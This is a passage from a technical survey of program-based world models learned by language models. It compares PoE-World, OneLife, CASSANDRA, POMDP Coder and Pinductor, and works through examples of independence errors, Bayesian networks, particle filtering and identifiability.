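PoE-World and WorldCoder used the same planner and at most 3,000 steps of play after the demonstration. PoE-World did better than every other agent that had little data, and it was the only agent to reach the key. It still played Pong poorly, losing by about 21 points to 9. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it but won easily with 20 million.

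The planner makes random choices, so it ran three times with each learned model in Montezuma's Revenge, and the perfect score of 100 apparently counts the best of the three runs. The constraint experiment showed that single tries succeeded only about half the time.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct their object detector, OCAtari, by hand. OCAtari reads object positions from the game's memory, but it missed some objects and misplaced the boxes around others, so contacts in the data didn't match contacts in the game. They say the corrections made it infeasible to test the whole Atari collection. They also wrote the function that detects when two objects touch, which many of the laws rely on. The results therefore show that a language model can learn a game's rules of motion from less than a minute of play if someone first supplies a reliable description of every frame.

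A learned model can also serve as a practice environment. PPO needed a million steps in the real game to do better than random play, but only 200,000 when it first trained inside PoE-World's model.

### Laws with preconditions

PoE-World's laws predict positions and velocities. A survival game also has inventories, crafting recipes, health, terrain and creatures, and most of its rules have no effect in any given step. OneLife, which Khan and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives each law an explicit precondition and effect, and a law makes no prediction when its precondition is false. For example, one law applies only if the action is "make a stone pickaxe" and the player has at least one piece of wood and one of stone. It removes one of each from the inventory and adds the pickaxe.

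The model combines the active laws separately for each observable, using a weighted product. The list of observables comes from the flattening function described earlier, which Khan and colleagues call the observable extractor. To simulate a step, the model samples a value for each observable.

Preconditions also simplify fitting, because each step affects only the weights of the laws that were active. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, that step provides evidence about the weights of the laws for player movement and zombie movement, but the weight of the law for collecting wood doesn't change.

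Khan and colleagues say PoE-World's method adds noise in complex environments because irrelevant laws contribute uniform predictions. But an exactly uniform prediction cancels out of a product, so it can't affect the combined probabilities or the fitted weights. Skipping inactive laws certainly saves computation, but the reported improvement in accuracy probably comes from some other difference between the two implementations.

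OneLife also learns from less guidance. A language model agent explores the game for one episode, with instructions to discover as many mechanics as it can but no rewards and no description of the rules. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with about 100 for an agent that acts at random. After the episode, a program finds every part of the state that changed in each step and prompts a language model for laws that explain the change. The program also prompts the model to guess rules that the exploring agent has not seen, such as other crafting recipes. These guesses may be useful because the exploring agent often failed to reach the more advanced tools and sometimes forgot what it had learned.

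### Testing the laws in Crafter-OO

Crafter is a survival game whose state is scattered across many objects in the running program, some of which refer to one another. Crafter-OO rebuilds the game with all of its state in one record and provides a function that takes this record and an action and returns the next record. A law can therefore read anything that affects the outcome, and an experimenter can set up any situation directly.

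Khan and colleagues wrote more than 40 short scenarios that cover the game's mechanics, including some rules that ordinary play would rarely reach. The scenarios often come in pairs. For example, the player mines iron with the right pickaxe in one scenario and tries to mine it without one in the other.

Their first kind of metric is state ranking. For each step, programs called mutators create false next states that break a rule, for example by teleporting a cow or producing the wrong item from a recipe. The world model scores the true next state and these fakes, 7 to 11 candidates in total. Rank@1 is the share of cases in which the true state gets the highest probability. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the true state's rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58.

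The second kind is state fidelity. The raw edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the world model's generated next state into the true one.

| Model | Rank@1 | MRR | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.54 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.76 |

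OneLife had the best ranking scores, and it beat PoE-World's fitting method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But in more than four cases out of five, it still gave at least one rule-breaking state a higher probability than the true state. Random guessing among 7 to 11 candidates should succeed 9% to 14% of the time, so PoE-World's 10.8% accuracy is no clear improvement on chance. OneLife's MRR of 0.479 implies that when the true state didn't come first, it typically came second or third.

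Fitting the weights improved the ranking but not the generated states, whose edit distance was 8.76 with fitting and 8.54 without. About 6% of the fields were wrong in both cases. This error rate is hard to interpret because most of the game state stays the same from one step to the next. A model that predicted no change might score quite well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the learned model could choose the better of two hand-written plans in three scenarios. An earlier section described the first, fighting zombies with or without a sword. In the second, the player either makes a pickaxe before mining stone or tries to mine with bare hands. The model predicted 3 stones with the pickaxe and none without it, as in the real game. In the third, the player crafts several swords, either reusing one table or building a new table for each sword.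 The model predicted 4 swords with one table and 2 with new tables, again matching the game.

The model therefore gave the correct choice in all three comparisons, although coin flips would do so one time in eight. These results are compatible with the poor ranking scores because the plans depend on only a few rules. A model that includes the correct recipe for a pickaxe can compare the mining plans correctly even if it often predicts the wrong position for a distant cow. A planner that searches freely would be a harder test because it could choose actions for which the laws are wrong.

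### When the model draws each observable separately

PoE-World's laws and OneLife's laws share a more basic limitation. Both systems calculate the probability of a whole next state as

p(next state) = p(observable 1) × p(observable 2) × …,

with each factor conditional on the past and the action. They therefore treat the observables as independent once the past is known.

Suppose a shop's days are equally likely to be good, with many customers who each spend a lot, or bad, with few customers who each spend little. A model of this type can correctly learn that each quantity is high half the time, but it draws the two independently. A quarter of its simulated days therefore have many customers who spend little, and another quarter have few customers who spend a lot. Since half of the simulated days are impossible, a ten-day rollout contains no impossible days with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about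 0.1%.

The errors affect decisions. Suppose good and bad days are equally likely, and the shop has 300 customers spending $3 each on a good day and 100 spending $1 each on a bad day. Its true average revenue is ($900 + $100)/2 = $500, but the model predicts 200 × $2 = $400 because it multiplies two separate averages. It also gives the worst outcome a probability of 25% instead of 50%. The chance of two bad days in a row is 25%, but the model's estimate is about 6%, so a shop that can't survive two bad days would look much safer than it is.

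The problem shows up in the likelihood of the whole state, because the correct model gives each real day a probability of 1/2 and the independent model gives it 1/4. Checking each observable separately would miss it. Changing the weights can't fix it, because they only affect the distribution of each observable on its own.

The assumption is harmless when the rules determine every observable exactly, because no randomness is left to be correlated. This is why it did not affect the crafting plans. It is also harmless when the shared cause is already visible in the current state. For example, if yesterday's record included a forecast that settled whether today would be good or bad, the model could condition both quantities on it. The assumption causes problems when a shared cause first appears within the step.

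PoE-World's hard constraints can correct some of these errors because they check several attributes together. In the shop example, a constraint that both quantities must match would remove the two impossible combinations and leave the correct distribution. However, the constraints PoE-World learned concern only the player's position in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learning which variables depend on which

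CASSANDRA, from January 2026, drops the independence assumption. Lymperopoulos and colleagues argue that a business's number of customers and daily profit depend on each other even given everything about the previous day. Alongside its rule-based code, CASSANDRA uses a Bayesian network, which draws the random variables in order, each depending on selected earlier variables called its parents. In the shop example, it would draw the number of customers first and then the spending given that number, so it would not generate the impossible days.

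The rule-based code also consists of small parts. When the code makes a wrong prediction, GPT-4.1-mini proposes three repairs, each of which adds, removes or replaces a single function. The system accepts the best repair only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of recorded steps. In a theme-park simulation, the repaired code was right 94.5% of the time about whether an action would succeed. The figure was 85.9% before the repairs and 90.5% for a version of WorldCoder that the researchers adapted to learn from recorded data.

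The difficult part of building the network is finding the parents. Six variables can form about 3.8 million different networks without loops, and the system has to fit new distributions for each one that it tries. CASSANDRA uses a language model to narrow the search:

1. The language model puts the variables in a plausible causal order, using a description of the environment.
2. For each variable, it selects likely causes from those that come earlier in the order. This rules out loops.
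3. The system makes random changes to the network, such as adding, removing or reversing a link. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse network early in the search so that it doesn't settle too soon.

Each candidate network receives the score

average log-likelihood − λ₁ × (links / variables²) + λ₂ × log P("yes").

The middle term penalises complicated networks. P("yes") is the probability that the language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the network agrees with the description. With λ₂ = 100, lowering this probability from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers the score by about 68 points, so in practice a low P("yes") can rule out a network, and the data determine which of the remaining networks is selected.

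In the coffee-shop simulation, the search found a same-day effect of satisfaction on customer numbers that was missing from the description. It also added a false link between the coffee and milk stocks. The table lists the final budgets from the earlier section beside each version's one-step root-mean-square errors, and adds a version whose search started from a random network.

| Treatment of the random variables | Final budget | Error in money | Error in customers |
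|---|---|---|---|
| Full CASSANDRA | 9,951 | 128.8 | 32.6 |
| All independent | 4,853 | 126.1 | 37.0 |
| Search from a random network, no language model | 1,670 | 127.3 | 31.3 |
| Chained in a random order | 988 | 133.2 | 30.3 |

The one-step errors are close together, and the version with the smallest error in customer numbers finished with the least money. Lymperopoulos and colleagues explain that the shop changes smoothly from day to day, so a model can predict tomorrow well from correlations that fail when a planner changes prices or orders. The language model contributed a lot, since a search that relied on the data alone (third row) did much worse than treating the variables as independent.

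In the theme park, the gap in survival between the full and independent models grew over time. After 10 days, 95% of parks were still in business with the full model and 90% with independent variables. Survival stayed at 95% with the full model, but with the independent model it dropped to 54% by day 20 and to its final level of 29% by day 30. The one-step errors were again close, at 0.248 for the full model and 0.254 for the independent one.

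WALL-E, a system in which a language model predicts each next state, kept at most 27% of parks open for 50 days. This comparison is less informative because WALL-E's predictions were so slow that its planner had time for only two rounds of search per decision, compared with 90 for CASSANDRA's.

Both experiments relied on the real simulator. The coffee-shop planner used it for the rule-based effects, and the 84 training runs for the theme park came from an agent that planned with it. The theme-park model therefore learned from competent play that an agent in an unfamiliar environment could not have produced, although it was tested on park layouts that were not in the training data. CASSANDRA also received the game's documentation and a list of which variables were random. OneLife had none of this help, so CASSANDRA's better results don't show that it would learn more from a single unguided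 episode.

### How finely to divide the model

Fixed rules can interact, just as random variables in a Bayesian network can depend on one another. Each law in PoE-World or OneLife reads the state as it was before the step, so it can't use another law's result from the same step. If the player moves onto a square and picks up what is there in one step, the law for picking things up has to compute the new position itself. A single program can avoid this by running the two rules in order. *Mind-Studio* lists update order among the things a useful world model should preserve.

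Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) compared several ways of organising the code in *OPINE-World*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same recorded actions from one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle game under each condition. In one condition, Claude had to write a single transition function, and in another it had to put the rules for each type of object in a separate class. In a more flexible condition, it separated the rules by type only where this was easy, and in a control it had no restrictions.

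The strict division by type predicted unseen steps worst, even though it used more tokens on average. Many effects involved several objects at once and didn't belong to any one of them. When the language model chose the wrong types early on, repairing the code later took a great deal of work. The flexible version predicted best and took the least work to repair after a single rule changed. Its advantage shrank when a new level introduced mechanics that affected several types of object. The experiment covers only one deterministic game, but it is a good reason not to set the divisions before the learner has identified which objects interact.

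Another option is to let small rules score complete next states. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, have a language model assign a probability p to each of several candidate next states. Python rules then examine each candidate as a whole. Most rules return zero, but a rule that applies returns a positive or negative score e, and the system chooses the candidate with the highest value of

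p × exp(γ Σ wᵢeᵢ).

The wᵢ are fitted weights, and γ sets the overall influence of the rules. This is again a weighted product, but each rule takes the complete state as input, so it can penalise an impossible combination, such as many customers with no sales, and the state variables don't have to be independent.

Combining the rules with a language model helped more on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks, than on WebShop, a simulated online store. On ScienceWorld, a small Llama model chose the right next state 61.7% of the time, the rules did so 54.7% of the time, and the two together reached 68.3%. On WebShop, the rules alone reached 91.5%, and adding the language model raised this to 92.2%. Fitting the rules' weights, instead of weighting every rule equally, added 2.6 percentage points on average. These were multiple-choice tests, so the right answer was always among the candidates.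 When an agent has to generate its own candidates, the rules can only rank what the language model proposes.

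## Tracking hidden state and learning without seeing it

WorldCoder and OneLife learn from records that contain the full state of the environment at every step. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such record because its camera shows only part of its surroundings. To act well, it has to estimate the rest from what it has observed, and learning a world model requires finding a program that describes states it never fully sees.

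### Updating a belief

With a correct program, an agent can calculate what to believe. In the Tiger program, where listening is 85% accurate, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. After each action, it first runs this belief through the transition program. Here that changes nothing, because listening doesn't move the tiger. It then multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent hears "left", this gives

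P(tiger left) = 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second "left" raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second sound is "right" instead, both states give the two sounds the same likelihood, 0.85 × 0.15, and the belief returns to 0.5.

Each "left" multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same number. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so seven "lefts" and five "rights" lead to the same belief as two "lefts" alone. With the earlier rewards of +10 and −100, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one "left" and about +6.7 after two.

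The transition step matters when the hidden state can change. Suppose the tiger switches sides with probability 0.1 before each sound. The belief of 0.85 then falls to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 before the second sound, and a second "left" raises it to 0.95 instead of 0.97.

### Tracking a belief with particles

Exact updating requires a probability for every possible state. An eight-by-eight MineSweeper board with ten mines has about 1.5 × 10¹¹ possible layouts, so an agent would normally use a particle filter instead. With ten particles, one update in the Tiger problem works like this:

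1. Draw ten states from the initial-state program. Suppose that five have the tiger on the left and five on the right.
2. Run each particle through the transition program with the action the agent took. Listening leaves them all unchanged.
3. Weight each particle by the probability it gives to the observation. After "left", five particles have weight 0.85 and five have 0.15, so the first five hold 85% of the total.
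4. Resample by drawing ten new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights. On average, 8.5 of the new particles have the tiger on the left.

Without resampling, the weights from successive steps would multiply together until a few particles had nearly all the weight and the rest wasted computation. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10, and it falls to about 1 if one particle has almost all the weight. In the example, it is 6.7 after the first "left".

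But resampling can also eliminate the correct state. There is a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance that all ten draws put the tiger on the left. The filter then gives the right side a probability of zero, and no later sound can raise it because listening never moves the tiger, a failure called particle collapse. After one "left", the correct probability that the tiger is on the left is only 0.85, so an agent with a collapsed filter may soon open the wrong door. With 100 particles, initially split evenly, the chance of collapse at this step would be less than one in ten million, but larger hidden states need far more particles for the same protection.

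Rejuvenation can restore the lost possibilities. The filter draws fresh starting states, replays all the agent's actions through the program and keeps the particles that best explain the whole record. Suppose the agent has heard "left", "right", "right", and every particle has the tiger on the left. A fresh particle with the tiger on the left gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.019, and a fresh particle with the tiger on the right gets 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.108. The fresh particles therefore give the correct probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the right.

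Rejuvenation takes a lot of computation in long episodes, because each new particle has to replay the entire history and most starting states will conflict with some part of it. In grid-world experiments, Curtis and colleagues used only ten particles but allowed up to 500,000 rejuvenations.

Another option is to sample some hidden variables and calculate the rest exactly, which is called Rao-Blackwellisation. Suppose a robot is lost in a corridor with ten doors whose locks are independent. Each particle could hold one possible position for the robot and ten separate lock probabilities, so the filter would not need to sample from the 1,024 possible lock patterns. This can also help with planning, because the size and structure of the belief affect how much computation a planner needs (*Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, 2026).

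An agent could also leave the tracking to a language model, but language models seem to handle partial beliefs poorly. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models navigated nine rooms whose connections were hidden. Some models received statistics, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of layouts. When these models wrote the problem in PDDL, they treated the statistics almost as facts. A plan that relied on four such connections would work only 47% of the time if the connections were independent. Planning all the way to the goal with these statistics took about 40% fewer model calls than planning only from observed facts, but it led to more failed attempts.

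### POMDP Coder learns from states revealed afterwards

In POMDP Coder (Curtis and colleagues, May 2025), a language model writes the four Pyro programs described earlier. Its ten demonstrations include the hidden states, and after each of its own episodes the agent receives the true states it passed through. In Tiger, the agent would be told afterwards where the tiger had been.

With access to the states, the system can learn each program separately. To learn the observation program, for instance, it only needs to compare known tiger locations with the sounds that followed. The system runs each candidate many times on the recorded inputs and looks for recorded outcomes that the candidate never produces. It shows the language model some of these outcomes, along with what the candidate produced in the same situations, and requests a repair. A version of REx chooses which candidate to repair.

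Curtis and colleagues tested POMDP Coder on two classic problems, Tiger and RockSample, and on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby cells. POMDP Coder matched or beat the other learning methods on all seven. The alternatives included tables of counts from the demonstrations, a policy that copied the demonstrations, and a language model that chose each action directly. The tables and the copying policy generalised badly because most tasks had far more possible starting states than the demonstrations could show.

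Coverage is the share of recorded outcomes that a program can produce. Before the agent had played any episodes itself, the programs' coverage of held-out data showed which parts were hard to learn.

| Program | Empty | Corners | Lava | Rooms | Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observation | 92% | 88% | 100% | 93% | 94% |
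| Initial state | 100% | 100% | 56% | 75% | 24% |

The rules of movement were easy to learn, but the range of possible starting states was not. Each demonstration contains many moves but only one start, so ten demonstrations give only ten examples of starting states. In Unlock, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the initial-state program covered 88% of the starts in the training data but only 24% of the held-out ones. Some of this shortfall may come from how the system measures coverage. The agent's position and direction and the key's position can combine in hundreds of ways, and a correct program might not produce the recorded combination in a limited number of runs.

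Both demonstrations and further play were useful. Without further play, the agent sometimes walked into lava because the demonstrations hadn't shown that lava was deadly. Without demonstrations, the agent explored at random and rarely used the key, so the learned program often omitted what the key does.

Curtis and colleagues also used POMDP Coder on Spot, a walking robot with an arm, which had to find and pick up an apple. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three cabinets. In a large lobby with more than 20 pieces of furniture, it was on one of five round tables. People demonstrated each task ten times by keyboard. One of the methods compared used a hand-written belief that the apple was equally likely to be anywhere in the search space. It succeeded in all ten runs in the small room and eight of ten in the lobby, with average discounted rewards of 0.68 and 0.40. With a discount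 of 0.98 per action, a reward of 0.68 corresponds to getting the apple after about 19 actions.

Curtis and colleagues report that POMDP Coder searched more efficiently because it learned what kind of furniture the apple would be on without memorising particular positions. This was a favourable case for learning from revealed states, because only the apple's position varied and every successful search revealed it.

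### What coverage misses

Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem listens 100 times and hears the correct side 85 times. A program with a listening accuracy of 0.5 can produce both correct and incorrect sounds, so it gets full coverage, as does a program with an accuracy of 0.85. Their log-likelihoods are

100 × ln 0.5 ≈ −69.3

and

85 × ln 0.85 + 15 × ln 0.15 ≈ −42.3.

The second program makes the record about 5 × 10¹¹ times more probable. The difference also affects decisions, because with an accuracy of 0.5, no sound changes the agent's belief. The agent can then only guess which door to open, with an expected reward of −45.

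Coverage does penalise the opposite mistake. A program in which listening always gives the correct side can't produce the 15 errors, so it covers only 85% of the record. The measure therefore penalises programs only for ruling out too much, which is how Curtis and colleagues explain the overly broad distributions mentioned earlier. In the apple search, a program that allowed the apple to be anywhere would have full coverage, but the robot would waste time looking under chairs.

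A better procedure would probably use coverage to find the program's structure and likelihood to fit its probabilities. If the true states are available, Tiger's listening accuracy is easy to fit, because the best value is 85/100. Curtis and colleagues propose something similar as future work, using inference on the generated program's variables to bring its distribution closer to the data.

### What observations can reveal on their own

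Simulators can provide hidden states without extra work. Curtis and colleagues note that outside simulation, someone has to label the states, install external cameras, or have the robot explore the whole scene after each episode.

Another approach is to reconstruct the states from video. *PO-PDDL* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends PDDL with beliefs, partial observability and random outcomes. Its system infers the sequence of symbolic states behind recordings of a real robot. Where an inferred state conflicts with the video, the system infers that something was hidden. For example, if a robot opens a drawer and finds a cup, the cup was probably in the drawer in earlier frames too, although it wasn't visible. The system then learns probabilistic transition and observation models from the reconstructed states. In tests on long manipulation tasks with real robots, it beat existing methods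 for learning PDDL and POMDP models, and planning took much less computation. However, mistakes in the reconstruction could become training data for the models.

It is also possible to learn without reconstructing the states first, because observations contain information about one another. Suppose nobody ever reveals where the tiger was, and the agent wants to know how accurate its hearing is. If the accuracy is q, two sounds from the same round agree with probability

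q² + (1 − q)².

If 74.5% of pairs agree, the accuracy q must be either 0.85 or 0.15. An accuracy of 0.15 would mean that the sounds usually come from the wrong side. More listening can't rule this out, because relabelling the tiger's two positions turns one program into the other without changing the probability of any record of sounds. Opening doors can show which value is correct. If the treasure is usually behind the right-hand door after several sounds from the left, the accuracy is 0.85.

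A property of a model is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In this example, the accuracy is identifiable only up to a swap of labels from sounds alone, but fully identifiable from sounds and rewards together. A single sound per round would give no information about accuracy, because "left" would come up half the time for any q.

### How Pinductor scores a program without seeing states

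Pinductor, which Six and colleagues introduced in May 2026, learns from observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode signals. The language model writes all four POMDP programs in one reply. Pinductor then uses these programs to run a particle filter along each recorded episode and measures how well the particles account for the observations.

This requires some tolerance for error, because the language model usually writes deterministic observation code. Without it, a particle that predicts one cell incorrectly would get zero weight, and a slightly wrong program could lose all its particles at once. Pinductor therefore uses the softened likelihood described earlier, proportional to exp(−d/κ).

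In MiniGrid, the agent sees a three-by-three patch of cells and occupies one of them. If a fraction r of the other eight cells match the prediction, the distance d is approximately −log r³, plus 1 if the agent's direction is wrong and another 1 if the object it carries is wrong. Six and colleagues set κ to 0.2, so one wrong cell reduces a particle's weight to (7/8)¹⁵, about 13% of the weight for a perfect match. Two wrong cells reduce it to 1.3%, and a wrong direction to 0.7%.

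The score for a whole program is the average over recorded episodes of

Σₜ E[log P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)],

where E is an average over the states in the updated belief. This belief has already taken the observation oₜ₊₁ into account, so the score is not the log-likelihood of the record, as Six and colleagues point out. The log-likelihood would measure how well the program predicted each observation beforehand.

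The difference gives Pinductor a weakness similar to that of coverage. Suppose one program puts an apple on one of five tables and another puts it in one of 50 places, including those tables. If the robot then sees the apple on the third table, the first program gave this a probability of 1/5 and the second 1/50, so the first has ten times the likelihood. But after the update, nearly all the weight in both beliefs is on particles with the apple on the third table, so the two programs get almost the same score. Using few particles happens to penalise the broader program. With ten particles, the broader program has none on the correct table 82% of the time, compared with 11% for the narrower one, although rejuvenation can later supply the missing particle.

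Pinductor gives the language model the candidate's code, its score and specific failures, such as steps where the predicted view was far from the real one. It also lists situations in which the transition programs written so far disagree. For each particle and action, each program votes for a next state. If n programs vote and V(y) of them predict state y, the disagreement is

−(1/log n) Σ (V(y)/n) log (V(y)/n).

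This is 0 if the programs all agree and 1 if they all predict different states. With four programs, a three-to-one split gives 0.41 and a two-to-two split gives 0.5. The calculation includes actions the agent did not take, so it can reveal uncertainty about situations missing from the record.

Disagreement between the programs doesn't affect the score or lead the agent to test which one is right. The planner uses one selected program and may gather information about the hidden state that program models. The agent would make better use of the disagreements if it also chose experiments to settle them.

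### How well it works

Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on five MiniGrid tasks, on MineSweeper, and on Block, in which a gripper rearranges six numbered blocks in three columns. Observations in Block include only the block the gripper holds and the stack in its current column, not which column that is. They ran POMDP Coder with the same language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the same demonstrations, but also gave it the hidden states. They also tested PPO with a memory and DreamerV3, an agent that learns a neural world model. The DreamerV3 results below are for a version that started with the same demonstrations.

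| Method | Online episodes | Corners | Lava | Unlock | Four Rooms | Block | MineSweeper, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True programs, same planner | none needed | 93% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 97% | 60% |
| POMDP Coder | 3 | 80% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Pinductor | 3 | 83% | 83% | 53% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| Pinductor, one model call | 0 | 14% | 8% | 11% | 5% | 49% | 14% |
| DreamerV3 | 1,000 | 97% | 39% | 87% | 91% | 75% | 20% |
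| PPO | 1,000 | 67% | 15% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The figures are win rates. On the fifth MiniGrid task, an empty room, both Pinductor and POMDP Coder won every time.

Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder except on Block, even though it had no access to hidden states. Their win rates on Four Rooms differ by 20 points, but each comes from only 30 episodes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pinductor was also competitive with DreamerV3 after less than a hundredth of the online play, although DreamerV3 won more often on four of the six tasks in the table.

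The language-model methods' advantage over reinforcement learning is smaller than it looks, because only those methods received a description of each task. For Lava, the description includes the goal's location and the fact that a wall of lava fills most of one column, with exactly one gap. Without a description, Pinductor's average reward fell from 0.59 to zero on Lava and from 0.43 to 0.13 on Four Rooms. DreamerV3 with demonstrations scored 0.26 on Lava and 0.48 on Four Rooms.

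A more capable language model helped only up to a point. On Lava, Qwen3 14B won 10% of episodes, Qwen 3.6 Plus won 83% and Claude Opus 4.7 won 87%. On Unlock, they won 0%, 53% and 50%. The true programs won every Unlock episode, so the learned programs had plenty of room to improve, but switching from Qwen 3.6 Plus to Opus, the strongest of the three models, didn't improve them.

The low win rates after a single call show that the repair loop and further play matter, but they don't show that the language model's first rules were wrong. Six and colleagues checked the single-call programs against every state and action. On Four Rooms, 40 of 49 had exactly correct transitions, rewards and observations, yet single-call runs won only 5% of episodes. They attribute the losses to belief tracking and planning, but the true programs won 80% with the same filter and planner, so these can't be the whole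 explanation. The initial-state program is a more likely cause, because the check didn't include it. Knowing how doorways work doesn't help an agent much if all its particles put the doorways in the wrong places. This explanation would fit POMDP Coder's difficulty with initial states, and it would mean that most of the improvement on Four Rooms came from learning where things could be.

### When even the true programs fail

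Pinductor and POMDP Coder never won on the medium and hard MineSweeper boards. The true programs won only 3% of games on the medium board and none on the hard one, so a better learned program would not have helped much. Winning takes 30 safe clicks in a row on the medium board and 54 on the hard one, but the planner could look only one or two clicks ahead. The medium board also has about 1.9 million possible mine layouts, compared with 120 on the easy board, and the filter had only 80 particles. Six and colleagues conclude that larger budgets alone would not be enough and that these boards need better inference and planning.

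For MineSweeper, Six and colleagues also had to change the score, adding a penalty for wrong reward predictions. Hitting a mine mainly affects the reward and ends the game, while the observation shows only the number of neighbouring mines and the position of the last click. A score based on observations alone would therefore miss many errors in the rules about mines. As in Tiger, the rewards contained information about the hidden state that the other observations lacked.

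Pinductor has not had a comparable test with random events. The standard MiniGrid tasks, Block and MineSweeper are all deterministic once the starting state is set. Six and colleagues also tested MiniGrid variants they call stochastic, but these vary the layout, goal or starting position between episodes. The experiments therefore don't show whether Pinductor could learn that a door sticks 10% of the time, or that a microphone is 85% accurate.

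In preliminary trials on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did poorly. Some programs had sensible equations of motion but the wrong constants. *VisualPatchWorld* addresses this by setting the constants with a numerical optimiser, so the problem may be easier to fix than the failures on MineSweeper.

### A rule that the demonstrations never tested

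Pinductor's failures on Block came from some learned programs getting one rule wrong. When the gripper is at the end of the row and tries to move further, it should stay where it is, but these programs moved it to the opposite end. An optimal solver had produced the demonstrations, and because pushing the gripper against an edge is useless, none of the 780 steps did so. Both rules therefore fitted the demonstrations equally well.

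The wrong rule affected 17% of all state-action combinations. Pinductor solved 95% of the puzzles in the 19 test episodes where it used an exactly correct program, and none in the 11 where its program had the wrong edge rule. With the wrong rule, the planner repeatedly tried to reach the far column in one move, and 38% of the agent's actions changed nothing, compared with 6% with the correct program.

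These failed moves should have been evidence against the rule, but online learning didn't reliably correct it. Two of the ten runs started with the wrong rule and kept it for all three episodes. Three others started with the correct rule and then replaced it with the wrong one, and only one of these recovered. The score's tolerance for wrong predictions may be part of the reason. On Block, κ was 1, so a predicted observation with half its entries wrong still got an eighth of the weight of a perfect match.

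A wrong program doesn't always lead to bad decisions. On Lava, half the runs ended with inexact programs, but their average reward was 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the exact ones. The inexact programs treat lava as impassable, when in the real environment walking into it ends the episode without a reward. Trying to enter lava is never useful under either rule, so the best action is the same in every state. On Block, however, the error made a useless action look like the best one.

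Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on the task. If the agent needed to wait for one turn, the inexact lava program would wrongly predict that walking into lava was a safe way to wait.

If the data don't settle a rule, an agent can test it or avoid relying on it. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* presents two algorithms that learn PDDL models from partly observed states and guarantee that the models are safe to use. It also derives how much data each algorithm needs to learn a model that can probably solve new problems. On Block, a cautious planner could avoid pushing against an edge until it had seen what happens, and it would lose nothing because the move is never useful. If the untested action were necessary, as it could be in another environment, the same caution could prevent the agent from ever reaching its goal.

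### What the learner receives in advance

Pinductor receives a schema that lists what a hidden state contains, but never the state's values. In MiniGrid, the schema includes a full grid, the agent's position and direction, and the object it carries. The object types have names such as "lava", "key" and "locked door", and comments explain the actions. Pinductor therefore doesn't have to learn that the world is a grid or that the agent has a position in it.

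The MiniGrid prompt also contains a working function that calculates the agent's view from a full state. To write an observation program, the language model mainly has to call this function. For a real robot, predicting what the camera will show is often one of the hardest parts of the model.

Block is a cleaner test because Six and colleagues wrote this version themselves. Giving the classes generic names had no detectable effect on the programs. When they replaced the task description with a neutral sentence, only three of ten programs ran and one was exactly correct, compared with 36% correct under the full description. The language model may also have memorized MiniGrid from its training data. Its output mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs, even after the researchers replaced the meaningful names.

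A language model might be able to supply some of the schema itself. Six and colleagues gave a model only sequences of actions and observations, without names, rewards or a description. On Block, it inferred that the numbers represented items in stacks, identified the actions for picking up and putting down, and inferred that only one stack was visible at a time. It usually identified the key and door in Unlock, but it never identified lava as dangerous or inferred what MineSweeper was. The model described the environments in words, and the researchers judged those descriptions informally, so the results don't establish that it could design a schema good enough for planning.

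### The same request can produce different programs

Six and colleagues also sent an identical request for a Block model 50 times. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 replies (36%) were exactly correct. When they varied the random seed, 14 of 25 (56%) were correct, compared with 44 of 50 (88%) in the separate batch of single-call runs. One run, or even one batch, is therefore a poor guide to how well such a method works.

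If each call has a 36% chance of being correct and the calls are independent, five calls will include at least one correct program 89% of the time. It is therefore worth asking for several candidates, but the learner still has to recognise the correct one. On Block, a program with the wrong edge rule can fit the demonstrations as well as a correct one does, so the learner can't reliably choose between them using any score based on those demonstrations. A single attempt to push the gripper past the edge, from a column with blocks in it, would show which edge rule is correct.

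## Planning by running the program forward

An agent with a world model can simulate actions before taking one. Comparing a few prewritten plans takes the least compute, and training a policy on millions of simulated steps takes the most. Several kinds of search fall in between, and they differ mainly in how well they handle chance and hidden information.

### Comparing a few plans

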